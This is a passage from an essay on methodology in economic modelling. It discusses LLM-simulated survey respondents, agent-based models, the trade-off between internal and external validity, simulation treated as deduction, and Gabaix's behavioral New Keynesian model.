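Gui and Toubia propose telling the language model about the experiment, including that the price is drawn at random and from what range. This reduced errors by 1% to over 60% in models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human survey and tested it on product types left out of the training. The table gives the average error in the predicted chance of buying, in percentage points.

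| Fine-tuning of GPT-4o-mini | Tested with the ordinary prompt | Tested with a prompt describing the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| On the survey, with the ordinary prompt | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| On the survey, with the experiment described | 13.0 | 11.3 |

Human data helped far more than the new wording. The comparison of prompts is also confounded, which is the kind of problem the new prompt is meant to fix. The ordinary prompt describes GPT-4o-mini as a customer and the new one describes it as an expert in predicting customers, so some of the gain may come from the change of role. The new prompt is also hard to use inside a running simulation, where a bank's probability of default is not random because it depends on earlier withdrawals.

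A more general remedy is to vary the confounded details separately. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a study that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese people and English prompts for simulated Americans, so its results could reflect either culture or language. Running all four combinations of culture and language would separate their effects. Rajan and Ruaño could also delete their prompt's list of reasons to withdraw and check whether panic still spreads.

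In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) build agents from instructions based on economic theory and human data from a few "seed" games. They tested the agents on 1,500 new games drawn at random from 883,320. On average, the agents predicted people's initial choices better than either game-theoretic equilibrium or a standard model of limited strategic reasoning, and better than the same kind of agents without this preparation. They registered the tests in advance and used games with no existing human data, which largely rules out that the language model had seen the answers. However, the result covers only initial choices, and an economic simulation also depends on how people respond to each other over time. Horton advises the AI company Anthropic.

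To get more variety, modellers can mix agents with different set-ups. In the guessing game, this raised the relative spread of guesses from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. Saxena and colleagues instead tried "decision models", a new type of AI model that returns a probability for each option rather than text. Four leading ones, Jev, Perplexity, Mammoth and D1 Ultra, matched the spread of human choices better than language models did in the survey, the job experiment and a set of economic games. In the games, however, they were worse than language models at giving typical answers. None matched the human spread there much better than a model that gave every answer equal probability, and Jev matched it less well than that model did.

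Saxena and colleagues also warn that more capable models are not necessarily better substitutes for people, because they often behave too rationally in economic tests. They recommend fine-tuning decision models on human choices, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) offers a four-level scale and a checklist to distinguish models that only reproduce a pattern from those that show how it arises. Modellers have to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes. This makes weak claims easier to spot but does not test them.

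Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, use language models only for the strategic choices of companies, funders and a regulator in a simulated market for AI systems. Ordinary code handles scores, sales and consumer behaviour, and simple rules can also replace the language models. Most of the paper's statistics come from the rule-based version, because it can be run many more times. Dave and colleagues use runs with language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 to check the direction of the results and read the agents' stated reasons. A result that appears in both versions does not depend on the language model. If a result appears only with the language model, the modeller can attribute it to the model but still has to find out which part of the prompt or the training produced it.

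## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Language models are an extreme case of the trade-off, since they can respond to almost any situation but nobody can fully trace their answers to a cause. But Wall and Leitner's claim covers agent-based models in general, and there are good reasons to doubt that more realistic behaviour must make results harder to explain.

### Control over causes and knowledge of causes

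Wall and Leitner cite management scholars, including Jason Davis, Kathleen Eisenhardt and Christopher Bingham (2007), who argue that internal validity is a strength of simulation. They have a point, because a modeller can intervene in ways that no experimenter can. To test whether loss aversion makes a simulated market more volatile, the modeller runs the program twice with the same random draws, once with a loss-aversion rule and once without it. The two runs are identical until a loss-averse trader first acts differently, so any later difference in prices must come from the rule. An experimenter cannot put the same people through the same session twice in the same state of mind, so has to rely on random assignment to make two groups alike on average.

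Internal validity usually concerns whether one variable affects another, and in that sense it is about as high here as it can be. In their footnote on agent-based models, Wall and Leitner start from a result and ask which of the model's many causes produced it, which is a harder question.

A researcher can have complete control over a simulation and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a simulated economy has one rule that makes banks stop lending and another that makes firms panic and cancel their orders, and either is enough to cause a collapse. Switching off only one leaves the collapse unchanged. A modeller who tests the rules one at a time may therefore conclude that neither matters, despite perfectly controlled comparisons. Switching off both would reveal the mistake, but the modeller has to think of testing them together.

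Researchers can have excellent control over the causes in a model without knowing which ones matter. Defenders of simulation can reply that researchers can find out by running more versions of the model. This is a good reply when the model has five rules, but when it has fifty, researchers may run out of computing time or ideas about what to vary.

Control does not help with equifinality. Only evidence from outside the program can show whether real people follow the model's rules or other rules that produce the same pattern.

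### Simulation as deduction

Wall and Leitner contrast the proofs of analytical models with the numerical examples that simulations provide. Roberto Leombruni and Matteo Richiardi argued in 2005 that the contrast is smaller than it looks, because a simulation also deduces its results from assumptions. Richiardi (2012), in *Agent-based computational economics*, restates the argument with equations. Each agent $i$ has a state $x_{i,t}$, such as the price it charges, which changes according to a rule:

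$$x_{i,t+1}=f_i(x_{i,t},\,x_{-i,t},\,\alpha_i)$$

Here $x_{-i,t}$ is the state of everyone else and $\alpha_i$ contains the agent's parameters. An aggregate outcome $Y_t$, such as the average price, depends on all the agents' states at time $t$. These depend on the states one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Substituting the rule into itself repeatedly therefore gives

$$Y_t=g_t(x_{1,0},\dots,x_{n,0},\,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)$$

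A simulation's starting conditions and parameters determine its outcome exactly, as they do in a solved model. If the rules involve chance, the random draws are also inputs. In Richiardi's view, the two kinds of model differ only in how much we know about $g_t$, the function that maps the inputs to the outcome. A theorist can write down this function for a solved model and see how it changes with each parameter, whereas a simulation calculates its value for one set of inputs at a time.

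Suppose two shops each set today's price to the average of yesterday's two prices. If they start at $4 and $6, both charge $5 from the next day on, and $g_t$ is the average of the starting prices. Now suppose there are ten shops, and each cuts its price by 10% if it charged more than the average yesterday and otherwise raises it by 5%. Over ten days the shops make 100 of these either-or decisions, so the formula for the final average price could have up to $2^{100}$ branches, or about $10^{30}$, and each run of the model follows only one of them.

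This argument answers the complaint that simulation is not real mathematics, a complaint some simulators have encouraged. The psychologist Thomas Ostrom described simulation as a third "symbol system", separate from words and mathematics, and Richiardi rejects this as plainly wrong. But the deduction is only as reliable as the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg warns that the results of simulations are "not automatically reliable". Lehtinen and Kuorikoski add that two programming errors can cancel each other out and stay hidden for years.

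If simulations are deductions, economists' distrust of them needs explaining. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski searched the five most prestigious economics journals for articles with "simulation" in the title and found 47 in one database and 112 in another, with no sign of an upward trend. Many of these were about statistical methods. Yet economists readily use computers to solve the equations of an existing theory, and they trust statistical software whose inner workings few of them have examined.

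Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's explanation is that economists think they understand a result only if they can derive it themselves. Their ideal is a simple, solvable model that captures only a few important relationships. On this view, an economist who leaves the derivation to a computer has not understood the result, just as a student who can recite a theory's axioms but can't do the exercises has not understood the theory.

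Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe this attitude but argue that the weaknesses of simulation are not serious enough to justify rejecting the method. Still, working through a derivation shows where each assumption enters and what would change without it. Other economists can also reuse a theorem in their own models, which they seldom do with simulation results.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to people who do not know all the steps that matter for judging its result. A long simulation is opaque even if the code is public and every step is trivial, because nobody can follow a billion steps. Some proofs are opaque too, such as the computer proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accept it, although no human can check all of it. They know the theorem is true, but the proof gives them little sense of why.

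Agent-based modellers are in a similar position when they know that a crash follows from their assumptions but not which assumptions it depends on. Humphreys warns that for them "a misplaced sense of understanding is always a danger", because they usually look for conditions that are sufficient to produce a pattern without checking which are necessary. They can recover some understanding by watching runs and changing the rules. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Johannes Lenhard thinks simulation is a new kind of mathematical modelling because it combines opacity with the ability to do these things.

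Richiardi also suggests approximating the unknown $g_t$ with a surrogate. A surrogate can miss a tipping point, but Richiardi thinks this matters little if the "evil" parameter combinations that produce one are extremely rare, except in studies of rare events. That seems too relaxed for economics, since the tipping point in the Mark I+ model was at an ordinary interest rate.

### Is there a trade-off even in experiments?

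Wall and Leitner borrowed the idea of a trade-off from the literature on experiments, where it is disputed. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010) point out in *Why a Trade-Off?* that methodologists commonly make two claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that internal and external validity trade off against each other. The second is that internal validity is a precondition of external validity, because a causal relationship that might be spurious is not worth generalising.

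If internal validity is a precondition for external validity, a researcher cannot gain external validity by giving up internal validity. A change that strengthens the causal inference should either improve external validity or leave it unchanged.

The usual argument for a trade-off is that the controls that isolate a cause also make a laboratory artificial. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller examine several meanings of "artificial" and find none that supports this argument. If people behave differently because they know someone is watching, both internal and external validity suffer. If putting tokens into a common pot is a poor measure of trust, that is a problem of construct validity and does not improve internal validity.

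Anonymity is a more difficult case. Experimenters often keep players anonymous to each other, although people outside the laboratory usually know whom they are dealing with. But this only fixes one variable, how well the players know each other. With enough participants, the experimenter could vary it instead and see whether the result changes.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller's main example is a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six centres began to fine parents who collected their children at least ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. More parents came late at the centres with fines, and they kept doing so after the fines ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late, and learned from the fine that lateness had a modest price.

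On the standard view, an experiment in a real setting should have weak internal validity and strong external validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller argue that Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment fits neither description. A laboratory could hardly have reproduced the vague understanding between parents and teachers, so moving the experiment there would have weakened the causal inference. Gneezy and Rustichini were also cautious about generalising their result, because it might depend on the size of the fine or other details of the setting. Repeating the experiment elsewhere, for instance with people who arrive late for work, would help to rule out other explanations and show how widely the result holds.

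Later work has made similar arguments. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021), in *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, argue that the simple division into internal and external validity has displaced Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell's fuller 1979 scheme, which also emphasised construct validity. *A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* argues that internal and external validity, in the senses that matter most, rise or fall together.

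Jiménez-Buedo and Miller make a strong case that logic doesn't force researchers to choose between internal and external validity, but they set aside practical trade-offs too quickly. They mention in a footnote that organisations willing to let researchers assign treatments at random may be unusual, and treat this as merely a matter of limited resources. Repeating an experiment in ten cities also takes resources, and a researcher who has the resources for only one study does have to choose. Agent-based modellers face the same choice when they can spend a month either adding realistic rules or testing existing ones.

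In agent-based models too, internal validity is a precondition for external validity, but only for causal claims. If a modeller blames a simulated crash on herding when the real cause is the order in which traders act, the model doesn't support the claim that herding causes crashes in real markets, however lifelike its traders are. But Poledna and colleagues' model of Austria can predict next year's output well even if nobody knows which of its parts is responsible, so forecasts can sometimes have external validity without much internal validity.

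### Behavioural models that stay solvable

Economists can also make a standard model more realistic while keeping the mathematics simple. Brock and Hommes's crop market achieves this only partly, because economists can prove results about it but have no general formula for its prices. Xavier Gabaix's *A Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (2020) achieves it more fully. New Keynesian models, which central banks use to study interest rates, are equilibrium models in which firms change their prices only occasionally.

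People in Gabaix's model look ahead, but they pay less attention to things further in the future. If a rational person would expect income to be 1% above normal in $k$ quarters, people in the model expect it to be only $\bar m^k$ percent above normal, where $\bar m$ is between 0 and 1. With Gabaix's preferred value of 0.85, they expect income to be 0.52% above normal in a year's time when a rational person would expect 1%.

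The central equation is

$$x_t=M\,E_t[x_{t+1}]-\sigma\,\big(i_t-E_t[\pi_{t+1}]-r^n_t\big)$$

The output gap $x_t$ is the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would reach if firms could change prices freely. $E_t$ is the rational forecast, $i_t$ the interest rate and $\pi_{t+1}$ next quarter's inflation. The term in brackets is therefore the real interest rate minus its natural level $r^n_t$, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly spending responds to it. The inattention parameter $M$ equals $\bar m$ in the basic version. If $M=1$, people are fully attentive and this is the standard model.

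Substituting the equation into itself for each later quarter shows what $M$ does. Writing $\hat r_t$ for the term in brackets,

$$x_t=-\sigma\,\big(\hat r_t+M\,E_t[\hat r_{t+1}]+M^2E_t[\hat r_{t+2}]+\dots\big)$$

A promise to cut the real interest rate for one quarter, $k$ quarters from now, raises output today $M^k$ times as much as an immediate cut would.

| When the cut takes effect | Effect today if $M=1$ | Effect today if $M=0.85$ |
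|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 100% |
| In one year | 100% | 52% |
| In two years | 100% | 27% |
| In five years | 100% | 4% |

Economists had long found the standard model's prediction implausible, and they call it the forward guidance puzzle. Inattention removes most of it.

A similar equation for inflation contains firms' attention, $M^f$:

$$\pi_t=\beta M^f E_t[\pi_{t+1}]+\kappa x_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight people give to the next quarter compared with this one, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly output affects inflation. In the standard model, a central bank that never changes its interest rate leaves inflation free to follow many different stable paths. In Gabaix's model there is only one such path if

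$$(1-M)(1-\beta M^f)>\kappa\sigma$$

With full attention, $M=1$ and the left side is zero, so the condition fails. Here the more realistic assumption changes the result without any loss of internal validity, because the formula shows which parameter is responsible and how large the change must be.

Wall and Leitner could reply that such models avoid the problem by adding very little realism. Gabaix's households do not copy their neighbours or learn from their mistakes. The parameter $M$ stays the same however much is at stake, although people might well pay more attention to a central bank during a crisis. The equations also hold only near the economy's normal state, so the model describes tipping points poorly. As with diagnostic expectations, the economist still has to calculate the rational forecast first.

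The basic version also gives everyone the same attention, and this assumption matters. Suppose half the population has $\bar m=1$ and the other half has $\bar m=0.7$, so the average is still 0.85. The attentive half gives full weight to a promise about interest rates in five years, while the inattentive half gives it a weight of about 0.1%. The average weight is then 50%, compared with 4% if everyone has $\bar m=0.85$. The response of output also depends on what the two groups expect each other to spend.

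A formula doesn't guarantee that the economist has found the right cause in the real economy, either. In *The Discounted Euler Equation* (2017), Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson derived an equation of much the same form for rational households with uncertain incomes and limits on borrowing. If people ignore a central bank's promises about the distant future because they are inattentive, the bank might get a stronger response by explaining itself better, but that would do little if the reason is that they can't borrow.

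Gabaix's model is good evidence that a model can be both realistic and solvable when it departs from rationality in one well-chosen way. But theorists choose such departures partly because they keep the equations manageable, and there is no reason to expect that the most important features of human behaviour will also keep them manageable.

### Combining the methods

Researchers can combine a formula with a simulation. For an asset-market model that Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe, Blake LeBaron, Brian Arthur and Richard Palmer first solved a version with identical traders. They then simulated traders who each kept a set of forecasting rules, regularly dropped the worst and recombined the others. When the traders updated their rules slowly, the market behaved much like the solved version. When they updated quickly, the market never settled and showed several puzzling features of real markets,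 such as long spells of high volatility.

LeBaron and colleagues could check their program against the known answer from the solved version. They could also tell what caused the difference when they moved away from that version, because they could do so by changing only the speed of learning. Leitner and Wall's contract simulation uses a solved model in a similar way.

Simulation can also come before proof. Richiardi suggests using a quick simulation as scrap paper, to see which results might be worth trying to prove. A simulation alone can also show that an institution does not work as intended. One clear failure disproves the claim that it always works, so the objection that simulations provide only examples does not apply.

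Wall and Leitner suggest several ways to combine simulations with empirical research, besides taking agents' rules from experiments. Surveys can supply the agents' attitudes and beliefs. If researchers find an explanation in a single firm, they can build it into a simulation, check that the simulation reproduces what they saw, and then vary the conditions to see where else the explanation might hold. Simulations can also suggest hypotheses for researchers to test with data on many firms.

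One topic they recommend is incomplete contracts, which do not specify what each party must do in every event. Theorists have mostly studied these with equations and tightly restricted behaviour, while experimenters have observed how people behave in particular settings. Modellers could base simulated parties on the experimental results and have them renegotiate over many years, gaining or losing trust as conditions change.

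The choice of a main method depends on the purpose. The table draws on the advice of Wall and Leitner and of Richiardi.

| Purpose | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a result holds for all permitted parameter values | Analytical model | A proof covers every case |
| Measure how people respond to one change | Experiment | The participants are real and the researcher controls the change |
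| Understand one organisation in depth | Fieldwork | The researcher sees the full context |
| Show that an institution can fail | Simulation | One counterexample is enough |
| Work out how many different agents affect each other over time | Agent-based model | There is usually no formula |

A central bank could use most of these methods to find out whether a promise about interest rates would work. Gabaix's formula shows how the effect depends on attention. Experiments could measure how attentive people are to announcements about the distant future, and whether they are more attentive when the stakes are higher. An agent-based model could then give agents different levels of attention and let news spread between them. The modeller could start with identical agents and no spread of news, where the results should match the formula, and then add one difference at a time.
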